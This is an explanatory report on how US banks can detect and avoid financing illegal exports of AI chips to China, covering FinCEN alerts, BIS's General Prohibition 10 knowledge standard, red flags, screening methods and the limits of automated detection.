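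FinCEN's alert lists 14 red flags and a suggested response to each. Several would fit chip purchases well, such as a customer that receives money from an unclear source or money that doesn't match its business, or a recently formed Hong Kong company that sends large, round dollar payments and can't explain where it got the funds. FinCEN also tells correspondent banks to look for money that is quickly sent on and for payments between companies in unrelated lines of business, such as a kitchenware wholesaler paying a server dealer. In these cases it suggests checking the customer more closely or asking the foreign bank to strengthen its own checks.

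The alert of 8 September 2026 deals more directly with purchasing. In it, FinCEN (2026) lists seven red flags for front companies that buy aircraft parts for Iran, and gives a key term, FIN-2026-IRANAIR. Besides the newly formed companies with obscure owners, the red flags include general trading companies in free trade zones that order aircraft parts although they don't normally deal in them. They also include customers who order from a firm in one country for delivery to a freight forwarder in another. Such deliveries resemble those in the chip cases, in which servers often went to a warehouse or a shipping company before going on to China.

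These flags describe the orders, the companies and the delivery, and hardly mention payment. The May alert covers the money in more detail than these flags do, but has less about the goods. A bank would have to read both, and the 2023 notice, to get a full picture of a procurement front.

The legal question is also easier for banks when the buyer is Iranian. US sanctions prohibit most transactions with Iran, so a bank that finds an Iranian buyer behind a payment usually knows enough to report it. Finding a Chinese buyer behind a server purchase isn't enough by itself, because the sale may be lawful.

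### No alert on AI chips

FinCEN had issued no public alert to banks about AI chips by late November 2026. Its six numbered alerts up to early September cover child nutrition programmes in Minnesota, Iran's Revolutionary Guard, fuel smuggling on the Mexican border, student aid fraud, scam centres and Iranian aviation. FinCEN's *Press Releases* list further alerts in the autumn on the A7 payment network, Iranian religious charities and fraud in Minnesota.

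The November 2023 notice is also the last document that FinCEN issued jointly with BIS, according to FinCEN's list of alerts, advisories and notices, which runs to June 2026. FinCEN's later press releases don't announce another. BIS wrote to banks on its own in October 2024, but about export controls in general. No 2026 BIS guidance to banks specifically about AI chips has turned up, though FinCEN's lists would not include a document that BIS published alone.

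The list of key terms that FinCEN (2026) updated in July still includes both export-control terms. It also has separate terms for the 2026 football World Cup, payroll tax evasion in construction and counterfeit US passport cards, but none for semiconductors. FinCEN could add one without changing any rule, as it did for Iranian aircraft parts in September.

Besides public alerts, FinCEN holds closed meetings with banks, including one about Iran in September 2026, and issues unpublished advisories. Some banks may therefore have received advice about chips that outsiders have not seen.

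## When does a bank itself break export-control law?

A US bank that suspects a customer of buying controlled chips for a hidden buyer must report the suspicion to FinCEN. Separately, it must not finance or service a sale that it knows to be illegal. A bank that files a SAR on a customer and then knowingly pays for that customer's next illegal shipment still breaks export-control law, and a bank that refuses the payment must still report its suspicion.

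### Suspicion and knowledge

The reporting duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that the Treasury enforces. The duty also covers payments that a bank only has "reason to suspect", so a bank can breach it even if none of its staff suspected anything, as long as its records should have made them suspicious. The Act also requires banks to run programmes for detecting money laundering, so FinCEN can penalise a bank for a poor monitoring system as well as for ignoring a particular payment.

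General Prohibition 10, in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, bans financing illegal sales. As the law firm Paul Weiss quotes it, nobody may finance "or otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. The ban applies to items subject to the EAR, which include almost everything shipped from the United States.

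The phrase "in whole or in part" means that a bank can break the rule by handling only the deposit. The words "has occurred" extend it to transactions after the goods have left, such as a final instalment or a loan secured on servers that the lender knows were smuggled to Shenzhen. Whether the rule applies depends on the goods, so it also covers banks outside the United States, which have no duty to report to FinCEN.

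Under the EAR, knowledge has a wider meaning than in ordinary speech and includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a bank consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out that the same standard has been central to two decades of enforcement of the US law against bribing foreign officials.

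BIS has not put a number on "high probability", but it is clearly a higher standard than "reason to suspect", so a bank will sometimes have to report a payment it can lawfully make. If a year-old Malaysian company with a bare website sends $3 million to a server dealer, that may be enough for a SAR, but it would hardly show a high probability of smuggling.

A bank's account manager may have heard that a customer's servers are going to Hong Kong, while the payments staff have only an invoice number. BIS warns in its general know-your-customer guidance that a firm can be liable for what one employee knows, so the bank can't rely on the payments staff's ignorance.

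### Checks before and after a payment

In October 2024, BIS issued non-binding guidance on how it expects banks to avoid breaking General Prohibition 10. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, said that a bank with a method it considers better should write down what it does and why. But a bank that simply ignores the guidance may be leaving itself "wide open" to penalties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS ‘Asking More’ of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says*.

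The first recommendation is to check customers when they open an account and regularly afterwards. Banks should compare customers' names with BIS's lists, including the Entity List and the Denied Persons List, which names people and companies that BIS has barred from dealing in US exports. They should also use trade data to look for companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. A company on one of these lists may still have a bank account, but the bank should treat it as a higher risk, find out whether it trades in goods subject to the EAR and, if so, ask it to certify that it has adequate controls.

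These checks suit the Russian case better than the Chinese one. BIS does not recommend a comparable list of companies that have forwarded AI servers to China, and a front company formed last year is unlikely to be on any list.

BIS also asks banks to review payments for red flags after they go through. It accepts that banks usually know too little to judge each payment beforehand. But what a bank finds can give it knowledge about later payments involving the same customer or the other parties.

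Before a payment goes through, BIS recommends only that banks check names and addresses against certain lists, and only for cross-border payments and others likely to involve exports. The lists are the Denied Persons List, named military-intelligence organisations in China, Russia and eight other countries, and parts of the Entity List. Those parts cover Russian military buyers, companies linked to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and a group that includes Chinese supercomputing and AI chip companies. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it can establish that the export is lawful.

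The bank should check every party it learns of in the ordinary course of business, including the payer and payee in the payment message. It doesn't have to ask for more names just for this check, so it would usually miss a buyer on the Entity List that uses a front company.

### Four red flags

A single red flag in the joint alerts is not necessarily a sign of wrongdoing, but BIS says in its 2024 guidance that some flags may be enough on their own to give a bank knowledge. It gives four examples, illustrated below with invented cases involving servers.

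| Red flag | Example | What might clear it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer refuses to give details of end users, end use or ownership to banks, shippers or others | A reseller won't name the company that ordered ten AI servers | The buyer's name and contract, or proof that the sale needs no licence |
| A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list | The company receiving the servers has almost the same name as a company on the Entity List | Registration papers showing that they are different companies |
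| A company shares an address with a party on the Entity List or the main US sanctions list, or uses an address BIS considers high-risk | A Hong Kong trader is registered at a listed company's office | Evidence that both only rent a mailing address there, plus details of the real buyer |
| A payment due from a country of concern comes through another country or company at the last minute | A Singapore firm pays for servers that a Shenzhen company was going to buy | A licence that covers the Shenzhen buyer |

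A bank can notice any of these without knowing anything about chips. The refusal is probably the most useful for catching a front company, because a front's name and address may not be listed, but it can't honestly identify its real buyer. If the front lies instead of refusing, this flag doesn't apply.

The address flag will produce many false alarms in Hong Kong, where one company-services firm may provide a registered address to hundreds of unrelated businesses. If a bank can't resolve one of the four flags, BIS advises it to refuse further transactions. Hughes Hubbard notes that the four are only examples, so a bank that checks for nothing else could still be found to have had knowledge.

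### Clearing a flag

A bank can clear a flag by confirming that the goods are not subject to the EAR, that the particular licence requirement doesn't cover them, or that a licence or an exception permits the sale. Controlled chips shipped from California are almost always subject to the EAR, so the bank will usually need to know which chip is being sold, where it is going, and who is buying it.

BIS generally lets banks rely on what their customers tell them, unless the banks have reason to think it is false. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Department of Commerce Provides More Prescriptive Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2024), this means a bank doesn't normally have to investigate the goods itself. A dealer's letter saying that its servers contain only ordinary processors would usually be enough, unless the bank also held an invoice for H200s.

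The bank has to get licence details from its customer, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. The dealer's bank is best placed to ask, since the dealer is normally the exporter and holds the licence. A correspondent bank in New York would have to send the question through another bank.

A bank that has knowledge of a violation has almost no way to get permission for the payment. The EAR contains no licence exceptions to General Prohibition 10, and BIS says it generally doesn't authorise transactions that the rule forbids.

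### When BIS answers a report

BIS investigators can see the SARs that banks file, and BIS sometimes replies with further information about the customer or the transaction. For example, it might tell a bank that the servers its customer bought in March are now in China. This can give the bank knowledge that it could not have got from its own records. BIS then expects the bank to stop servicing illegal exports, if necessary by closing the customer's account.

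A bank that reports a customer may therefore be more restricted than one that noticed nothing. It can't avoid this by not reporting, because failing to report is an offence under the Bank Secrecy Act. It also can't tell the customer about the SAR when it refuses the next payment, but it can ask for the missing documents and refuse the payment if they don't arrive.

Investigators also sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can track the money. BIS's guidance doesn't explain whether such a request would protect the bank from General Prohibition 10, so a cautious bank would want a written answer.

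### Two payments by one customer

Suppose a computer reseller in Dallas receives $2.5 million from a Singapore company in March. Two days later it pays $2.4 million to a server dealer in California for eight AI servers. The reseller's bank, which knows that its customer sells computers, sends the payment. The reseller then ships the servers to Shenzhen without a licence.

The bank has helped pay for an illegal export, but it hasn't broken General Prohibition 10 because it didn't know about the plan, had no information that made such a plan highly probable, and hadn't avoided finding out.

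In April, the bank's monitoring software flags the account because nearly all the money left so quickly. An analyst asks who bought the servers, and the reseller refuses to answer. The bank now has good reason to file a SAR on the March payment. Its new suspicion doesn't make that payment a violation, because the bank had no knowledge when it sent the money.

In May, the reseller asks the bank to send the same dealer $3 million for ten more servers. The payment message looks just like the one in March, but the bank now has an unresolved flag of a kind that BIS says shows a high probability of evasion. If the bank sends the money and these servers also go to Shenzhen, BIS can charge it with knowingly financing them.

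The bank could argue that resellers often keep customers' names secret so that nobody can take their business. BIS would reply that the bank could have asked for the name in confidence and refused the payment if the reseller didn't provide it. If the servers stayed in Dallas, the bank would not be liable for an illegal export, however careless it had been.

The reseller could have cleared the flag in April by producing documents such as an order from a hospital group in Ohio and a contract with the data centre that would house the servers. Unless the bank had reason to doubt those documents, it could then have relied on them and made the May payment.

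The dealer's bank received both payments and asked no questions. It probably isn't liable for either, since nothing prompted it to ask and it didn't deliberately avoid finding out. Under the knowledge test, a bank that looks into its customers is therefore more likely to be liable than one that fails to notice anything. The Bank Secrecy Act partly corrects this by penalising banks that don't look into their customers.

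### A refused payment in Ohio

In August 2026, BIS applied the knowledge test to an exporter whose bank had refused to process two wires. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026), the Ohio company sold parts for machines that make the tops of drink cans, and one of its customers was in Russia. The bank refused the wires in December 2024, and the company told the customer that the embargo was the reason.

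The company asked its bank and lawyers about the rules but, before settling the question, also asked the Russian customer whether it would reissue the orders in a partner's name. A Turkish construction company then paid, and the shipping instructions named it as the "direct consumer", although Container Manufacturing knew the parts were going to Russia. BIS treated the bank's refusal as a red flag that the company should have resolved before exporting again, and charged it with knowledge for the two shipments that followed in March 2025.

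The company admitted ten violations and agreed to pay $1 million, nearly four times the value of the parts. The two knowing violations may explain the size of the penalty, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*.

BIS did not charge the bank, which had done what BIS asks of banks. The order does not identify the bank that received the Turkish payment. If it was the same bank, it received money through Turkey only weeks after refusing money for the same customer's orders, which would fit the fourth red flag in the table.

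### Liability without knowledge

BIS didn't need to prove knowledge for the other eight shipments, because an exporter can owe a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if it made an honest mistake. BIS can also penalise a company for causing someone else's violation. In January 2026 the German engineering firm Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese affiliate had arranged for local suppliers to deliver goods to a company on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*. A bank that only carries out a payment order is much less involved in the shipment than Exyte was, so its main risk is still General Prohibition 10, which has a knowledge test.

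Under US sanctions, a bank can owe a civil penalty for a prohibited payment even if it did not know who was behind it. The Treasury's sanctions office settled with Bank of America for about $11.7 million in October 2026 over 475 apparent violations. The causes included delays in updating watch lists and human error, according to Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026). Britain's sanctions office fined Deutsche Bank over two payments to a Russian streaming company. The bank had checked the company's name, but its data supplier had missed the sanctioned owner, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *UK sanctions watchdog fines Deutsche Bank after Russia-linked payments slip through screening*.

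Axelrod described sanctions as mostly "binary", since they usually forbid any dealings with a named party, and payment messages include names. Whether a chip sale is legal also depends on facts that payment messages leave out. If banks were liable for illegal chip sales even when they didn't know the sales were illegal, they would have to inspect the goods behind almost every electronics payment or stop handling many of those payments.

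The stricter rule can still apply to a chip purchase if someone involved is under Treasury sanctions. Being on the Entity List doesn't have that effect, although some companies are on both lists.

### Penalties, and who has paid them

A company that breaks the EAR faces a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime*. The $300,000 figure rises with inflation. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 03-Oct-2025* (2025) records that in September 2025 two parties paid $374,474, apparently the adjusted maximum, for sending one aircraft to Russia without a licence. If BIS counted the $3 million payment in the Dallas example as the transaction, the bank could owe up to $6 million for a transfer on which it had earned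 a small fee.

According to Global Trade Review, no action against a bank under General Prohibition 10 had become public when the October 2024 guidance came out. The following April, the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Intensifying Focus on Export Control Compliance by Banks* (2025) still discussed a first case as a possibility. It expected BIS to bring that case against a US bank with weak controls that had financed trade with a company on the Entity List.

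No such case appears to have followed by early December 2026. BIS's published settlements this year have been with companies that made, sold or shipped goods, including Applied Materials, Exyte and, in October, the software company Lambda Research. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Some of the letters may have gone to banks, but the published totals don't identify the recipients.

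BIS probably has practical reasons for this. To penalise a bank, it must prove the illegal export, the bank's part in paying for it, and what the bank knew at the time. Proving the illegal export is often enough to penalise an exporter. BIS also relies on banks for information, though that wouldn't stop it from charging a bank that had ignored an obvious warning.

Banks have paid far more for failing to report suspicious activity. On 13 October 2026 FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, of which $750 million goes to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act between 2018 and 2025. After it lowered the threshold at which its software opened a case, it found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 suspicious activity reports,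 covering almost $4 billion.

Some of the findings concern trade. Two online car auction companies took more than 680,000 money orders, many in patterns typical of laundering through car exports. They also received nearly $1 billion in suspicious wires, mainly involving Georgia, Belarus and other former Soviet countries. Customers who claimed to be in logistics or electronics sent money to China with descriptions such as "for goods". IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* reported that the Treasury also criticised the bank for not taking enough account of customers who relied heavily on payments from unknown third parties.

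BIS took no part in the action, and none of the reported violations was a breach of export-control law. Some of the cars may have needed licences, since the United States restricts many exports to Belarus and Russia, but the regulators penalised the bank for its monitoring and reporting. The wires also sent money to China, whereas in a chip purchase the money comes to an American seller. The finding about unknown third parties is closer to the chip cases, where an unrelated company often paid.

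### "Bankers are not engineers"

Banks object that they can't judge the goods. "Banks don't really have the technical knowledge," the trade compliance specialist Alberto Almaraz told Global Trade Review. He warned that banks might drop some customers, or leave countries where they do little business, because they can't tell which sales are legal. That could leave lawful data-centre companies in Malaysia or Thailand struggling to pay American chip suppliers.

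BIS wants real-time checks on payments that are "likely" to involve exports, but Gibson Dunn objected that a bank often can't tell which payments those are. It also said most banks would find it hard to check names against only part of the Entity List.

BIS says it isn't asking banks to classify goods. It accepts that exporters know more about their goods, lets banks rely on reasonable statements from customers, and leaves most checks until after the payment. This largely answers the objection that banks lack the technical knowledge. A bank can ask who will run the servers, and notice if it gets no answer, without knowing what an H200 chip is.

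The objection is stronger when a customer does answer. To clear a flag, the bank may have to decide whether a server needs a licence, which can depend on a chip's performance score, the buyer's parent company and a rule that BIS changed last month. A bank could hire a few specialists or ask the customer for the exporter's written classification of the goods. Either would cost little next to a $3 million sale, but the bank will do it only if something about the payment has already prompted it to ask questions.

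## How do banks screen trade payments, and what do they miss?

Banks check cross-border payments in two main ways. Before the money moves, screening software compares the names and addresses in the payment message with official lists. Afterwards, monitoring software looks for unusual patterns in each customer's account. Both produce alerts, and staff decide which ones need a closer look.

The main industry standard is *Trade Finance Principles* (2019). The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wrote it with the International Chamber of Commerce and BAFT, an association of banks that finance trade. According to the standard, a bank can screen an open-account payment only by the names disclosed in it.

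Letters of credit, which give banks more to check, have become rarer. Between 2014 and 2020, they and similar instruments fell by 58 percent as a share of the messages banks send over SWIFT, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. Growth in other kinds of message may account for some of that fall.

### Names and addresses

Screening software first puts names into a standard form, for example by dropping "Ltd" and punctuation. It then scores how closely each name in the payment resembles each name on the lists, and creates an alert if the score passes a threshold the bank chooses. The software can't look only for identical names, because one Chinese company name can have several spellings in Latin letters.

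A lower threshold catches more spellings but creates more false matches. *Trade Finance Principles* warns that reviewers may overlook real matches if there are too many false ones. It advises banks to manage their lists so the same false matches don't recur.

Better software would help with both problems. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested methods for deciding whether two records in sanctions data describe the same person or company. It compares them by F1, which combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. If those two shares are equal, a method with an F1 of 91 percent misses nine of every hundred true matches, and one with 99 percent misses one.

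Even perfect matching against lists would miss a new front company, because no list contains it. An agency can list a company only after learning what it does, usually after it has bought something, and its owners can register another company within days. *Trade Finance Principles* similarly says that countries that goods pass through on the way to a forbidden destination may not appear on any warning list.

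The Entity List names foreign parties, so screening against it also misses American companies such as Janford and Hao Global. BIS can put an American company on its Denied Persons List, but normally only after the company has broken the rules.

A bank can still detect a new front company that shares an address with a listed company, but the front company can rent a different address as easily as it can choose a new name.

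### A customer's usual payments

When a trading company opens an account, *Trade Finance Principles* calls for the bank to learn what the company buys and sells, who its main trading partners are, which countries they are in, and how much money it expects to move in a year. The bank can then compare the company's payments with that description.

A typical monitoring rule might flag an account when at least 90 percent of a large incoming sum leaves within three days. In the invented order of 40 servers, the front sent the dealer 97 percent of the $3.7 million it had received two days earlier, so the rule would flag its account. The rule would also flag a lawful importer that drew on a loan to pay its supplier.

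Hao Global, the long-dormant Texas company, should have been easy to find this way. BIS advises chip sellers to check whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, but that check would have been less useful because Hao Global was much older.

Software that compares payments with a customer's own history can also come to treat a front's payments as normal. The first large payment by the Southeast Asian company in the New York case might have stood out, but after a few months another would have looked routine. A new account has no history, so the bank has to compare its payments with what the customer said it would do. That comparison would flag a property company like Janford but not a front that described itself as a server distributor.

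The threshold matters as much as the rule. When Bank of America lowered its threshold, it discovered thousands of reports it had failed to file.

*Export Controls Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025), a guide from the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists, recommends using software to detect unusual behaviour and reviewing how trade flows changed after sanctions began. It gives no figures on how often either method finds diverted goods. The guide also suggests using questionnaires and direct inquiries to establish who the end user is, which would do more to expose a front company buying chips than software that analyses only payments.

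### Goods and customs codes

Some banks have tried comparing descriptions of goods with government lists of controlled items. According to ICC's *Financial crime risk controls* (2023), the word "sensor" produces 64 matches on the British control list, one of them for equipment that maps the seabed. Banks that screened against lists published by the Hong Kong and Singapore monetary authorities got more false alarms than they could manage. When banks rejected a transaction they had flagged for its goods, the reason was often unrelated to possible military use.

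AI chips should be easier to search for than sensors, because only a few dozen products are relevant and they have distinctive names. An invoice with "H200" on it is almost certainly for one of Nvidia's processors. But payment memos rarely include product names, and a server's model number may not show which chip is inside. A search for Nvidia's product names would also have missed the "Sandkyan Adapter Groups" in the Gatekeeper investigation.

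ICC notes that HS codes are usually missing from the documents banks receive. Even with the code, a bank learns little about whether a machine is controlled. FinCEN and BIS explain that customs officers classify machines by type, while BIS controls chips and servers by technical performance. An office server with two ordinary processors and an AI server with eight H200s can both fall under 8471.50, the six-digit code for a computer's processing unit.

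*ATLAS* (2025), a study of language models that assign customs codes to products, explains that the six digits are the same worldwide and that each country may add more. The extra digits are mainly for tariffs and trade statistics, so they don't usually indicate processing performance either.

According to ICC, software sold to banks often converts a written description of goods into an HS code, then compares the code with lists of controlled goods. This conversion makes AI servers harder to detect because it replaces a description that names the chips, such as "server with eight H200 processors", with a code that also covers ordinary servers.

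BIS has its own codes, which do separate them. Controlled chips come under 3A090.a, computers containing them under 4A090.a, and some servers under 5A992.z. An honest dealer already knows the code, so a bank with a reason to ask can get it. Without the dealer's help, the bank would have to know exactly which processors the server contains.

### Prices

*Trade Finance Principles* says banks generally can't feasibly check prices against outside data. Most goods have no public market price, and a bank doesn't know about volume discounts or differences in quality. The paper does allow for inquiries when a unit price is "manifestly unusual". An invoice of $3 million for an H100 server would meet that standard, but one of $400,000 probably wouldn't.

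Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, used software to search 100,000 customs records for odd prices per kilogram, exceptionally large shipments and vague descriptions. The software flagged 1,351 price outliers and ranked 1,288 shipments as high priority for customs inspection. As a check, Bin Ramli confirmed that it detected a surge of very large trades in early 2021, when a US law on ozone-depleting substances took effect. This shows that the software can detect a real change in the market, but not how many of the 1,288 shipments were illegal.

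Checking price per kilogram works better for chemicals than for servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $300,000 it costs about $2,300 a kilogram. In the invented order, someone declared each server to Hong Kong customs at $60,000, or about $460 a kilogram. An ordinary $10,000 server weighing 25 kilograms costs $400 a kilogram, so the false value would look more normal than the true one.

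### Documents under a letter of credit

When bank staff check the documents for a letter of credit, they can also screen every name in them, including the carrier and the consignee. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has published 31 red flags for sanctions evasion and the financing of weapons programmes. K2 Integrity found that trade documents contain the information needed to check the vast majority of the flags that apply to letters of credit. For open-account payments, it found that banks could check only about one flag in four from the payment message.

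Documentary collection falls between the two. The banks pass the shipping papers to the buyer in return for payment, but they don't examine the papers in detail because they have no letter of credit to compare them with.

Banks can verify some documents with outsiders. A tracking service can confirm that a ship made a particular voyage, and an airline can usually confirm an air waybill. In the invented order, this would correctly show that the servers landed in Kuala Lumpur. The flight to Hong Kong a month later would have a different waybill, which no bank had reason to request. According to ICC's 2019 policy statement *How Does Global Trade and Receivables Finance Mitigate against Proliferation Financing?*, banks "very rarely" see the end user of the goods, even with full documents.

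*Trade Finance Principles* concluded in 2019 that banks could not successfully automate the review of trade documents. In 2023 ICC described products that extracted and analysed descriptions of goods, but they mostly worked only after the transaction and cost too much for many smaller banks. That has probably changed, since current language models can read an invoice, look up a server's model number and identify its processors, and a bank could now have them do this for every letter of credit at little cost.

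These tools don't detect a well-made false invoice. A fictitious invoice like the one requested in the Gatekeeper investigation would have matched the $1 million payment it was meant to justify.

### Linking companies

Banks can also use software to look for connections between companies that claim to be unrelated. The software treats each company, person, address and account as a point, and draws a line between any two that share an owner or send each other money. It then looks for clusters, such as five server buyers with one director.

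Shared directors alone are a weak sign of a front company. *Who Sits Where?* (2026) mapped more than 50,000 directors and 85,000 companies in India and found that 58.6 percent of the directors sat on two or more boards, and more than 40 percent on at least three. The researchers curated the dataset, so the share among all Indian directors may be lower, but an alert for every shared director would still flag many family businesses and corporate groups.

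A shared source of money is more informative. If three server buyers in different countries each receive money from the same Hong Kong company just before paying a dealer, the company may be lending to them or paying on behalf of a hidden buyer. A loan contract should make clear which.

If the three buyers use different banks, a correspondent in New York is more likely to see this, because dollar transfers between two Asian banks often pass through New York too. In the invented order, if the same correspondent handled both the $3.7 million arriving at the front's bank and the $3.6 million deposit, it could see money reach the front and leave two days later. Software could detect this without knowing what the front was buying. The correspondent would not see the first transfer if it was in ringgit or passed through another bank.

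### Twelve warning signs, one order

The table applies twelve warning signs from the official alerts and guidance to the invented order. In this example, neither payer is on a list, and the front company opened in 2025 as an electronics trader.

| Warning sign | How a bank can check it | Result for the 40 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Payer at a transshipment point | Automatically, from the payment message | Alert on the Malaysian deposit |
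| Name resembles a listed party's | Automatically, from the payment message | No alert |
| Memo names a controlled technology | Automatically, from the payment message | No alert, because the memo gives an invoice number |
| Money leaves soon after it arrives | Automatically, from account records | Alert at the front's bank |
| Buyer formed after October 2022 | Automatically, from a company register | Alert |
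| Payer is neither buyer nor user | With the invoice | Alert on the $8.4 million from Hong Kong |
| Goods do not fit the buyer's business | With the invoice | No alert |
| Goods consigned to the issuing bank | With the letter of credit documents | Does not apply |
| Significant overpayment | With the invoice and market prices | No alert at $300,000 a server |
| Last-minute change of payment route | With the seller's earlier quotation | No alert, because the Shenzhen buyer never appeared |
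| Installation address unknown | With the seller's knowledge | Alert, because the only address is a warehouse |
| Data centre can't confirm power and cooling | With the seller's knowledge | Alert, because there is no data centre |

A bank could check three of the twelve from the payment message alone, about the same proportion as in K2 Integrity's larger count. Of those three, only the weak one about the payer's country produces an alert.

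The three strongest alerts are the unrelated payer, the missing installation address and the missing data centre. The dealer has the information on all three, or could get it with one email. Its bank could learn a lot by asking the dealer who the Hong Kong company is and where the servers will run, but the first payment message gives it little reason to ask.

The ICC recommends that banks focus on screening customers and the other parties to a trade, because it concluded from banks' experience that this works better than checking goods against a list.

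### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms if the payments it looks for are rare. Nobody has published how many payments are for diverted chips, but suppose a large bank handles 10 million payments, of which 100 are for diverted chips. The bank then handles about 100,000 other payments for each one the rule should flag.

| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
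| Share of diverted payments it catches | 80% | 50% |
| Share of other payments it wrongly flags | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 50 |
| False alerts | About 50,000 | About 1,000 |
| Total alerts | About 50,080 | About 1,050 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.16% | 4.8% |

The broad rule correctly clears 99.5 percent of lawful payments, but only about one in 626 of its alerts is for a diverted payment. If each alert took half an hour to review, the bank would need about 14 people working full time for a year. Reviewing the strict rule's alerts would take about 525 hours, less than a third of one person's working year, but the strict rule would miss 30 more diverted payments than the broad rule.

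A bank can do better by combining a broad rule with a second check. Suppose staff ask for the invoice and the end user's name after every alert from the broad rule, then use the answers to clear 98 percent of the lawful payments and, by mistake, 10 percent of the diverted ones. About 1,070 cases would remain, of which 72 would be diverted payments. The bank would find 22 more diverted payments than under the strict rule, with almost the same final caseload. However, staff would have to make 50,080 requests for information, nearly all to honest customers.

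Banks would have fewer false alerts to review if they screened a smaller set of payments. If all 100 diverted payments were among 20,000 made to known sellers of AI servers, applying the broad rule to those 20,000 would produce about 180 alerts, and 80 of them would be correct.

That is too optimistic, because lawful buyers of AI servers look more like fronts than the average customer does. But even if the rule wrongly flagged 10 percent of these buyers, 3.9 percent of the bank's roughly 2,070 alerts would be correct, compared with 0.16 percent when it screened everything.

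To do this, a bank needs a list of companies that sell AI servers. The dealer's bank knows what its own customer sells, and a correspondent bank could compile a list from the authorised resellers that manufacturers name publicly. The list would miss small brokers and sellers of second-hand machines, so some fronts would not be on it.

### Tests of automated detection

Researchers have tried to improve on simple rules by training graph models, which learn from the connections between accounts. These models can detect that five harmless-looking transfers form a chain, which a model that examines each payment separately would miss. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites work in which graph models reached F1 scores of up to 0.760, better than several older methods.

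That result comes from computer-generated data in which the researchers knew exactly which payments were laundering. The score also depends on how common laundering is in the data. Suppose one in a thousand of the generated payments was laundering, and the model wrongly flagged as many payments as it missed. It would then catch 76 percent of the laundering payments and wrongly flag about 0.024 percent of the others. At the same rates, it would give 76 correct alerts and about 2,400 false ones for the 10 million payments above, so about 3 percent of its alerts would be correct, compared with 76 percent on the generated data.

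Chip purchases may also be harder to recognise than the laundering in generated data. Launderers often split money among many accounts or send it in a circle back to its owner. A front company can pay for servers with one transfer in and one transfer out, and the money goes to a real supplier in return for real goods.

*Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested a different approach, giving a language model a text description of everything within a few links of a suspect company, along with a few worked examples. The model could point to red flags and explain its reasoning much as an analyst would. The test was exploratory and used invented scenarios modelled on common laundering methods, so the records were known to contain clues. Newer models are far more capable, and a bank could use one to draft a review of each of the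 50,080 alerts. But the model would have the same records as the analyst, and if these included no invoice or delivery address, the bank would still have to ask the customer.

Another problem with real data is that nobody knows which past payments or shipments were illegal. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (2022) therefore used a model that needs no labelled examples and searches shipping records for unusual combinations of details. The model outperformed comparable methods on trade data, but this approach can flag legal shipments that happen to be unusual and miss smugglers who copy ordinary trade.

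The same lack of known cases limits what banks can do about chips. The six US cases are too few to train a model, and the payments in them differ widely. Banks' suspicious activity reports provide many more examples, but a model trained on them would learn what banks already find suspicious. It would probably overlook buyers like the one in New York for the same reasons the banks might have.

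## What can be required of banks outside the United States?

In the New York case, the bank that could have learned most about the buyer was probably in Southeast Asia. A bank there reports its suspicions to its own country's authorities, not to FinCEN, and its government may not enforce US chip controls. US law can still affect the bank, because the chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they go and because American sellers usually want payment in dollars.

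### A US rule for foreign banks

General Prohibition 10 also binds foreign banks, and BIS says it can apply even if no American person or bank takes part. It covers US-origin goods anywhere in the world and some foreign-made goods that contain controlled US parts or are made with controlled US technology.

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur lends a customer 8 million ringgit to buy second-hand AI servers from a dealer in Johor, and the bank knows that the customer will smuggle them to Shenzhen. Both companies are Malaysian and the money never leaves the country. On BIS's reading, the bank has still broken US law.

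Enforcing a requirement on a bank outside the United States would be hard. BIS can't inspect the bank's files, and a bank with no US assets could ignore a fine. BIS could bar the bank from receiving American goods, which would matter to a bank that relies on American servers and software, but this would not stop the bank from making payments.

*Bankers Worldwide* (2024), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, nevertheless expected foreign banks to be the likelier targets. It predicted that BIS would most likely pursue those it believes continuously process questionable transactions, and suggested that foreign banks voluntarily disclose doubtful transactions to BIS to show good faith. No public case against a bank appears to have followed.

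### Questions from New York

The greater risk for a foreign bank is losing its access to dollars. If it can't answer its US correspondent bank's questions about a payment, the correspondent can refuse the payment or eventually close the foreign bank's account.

Bank secrecy laws in Singapore and Malaysia limit what a bank may disclose about its customers, so a bank there may need a customer's consent before answering questions about that customer. An honest buyer of $3 million of servers will normally consent so that its payment goes through.

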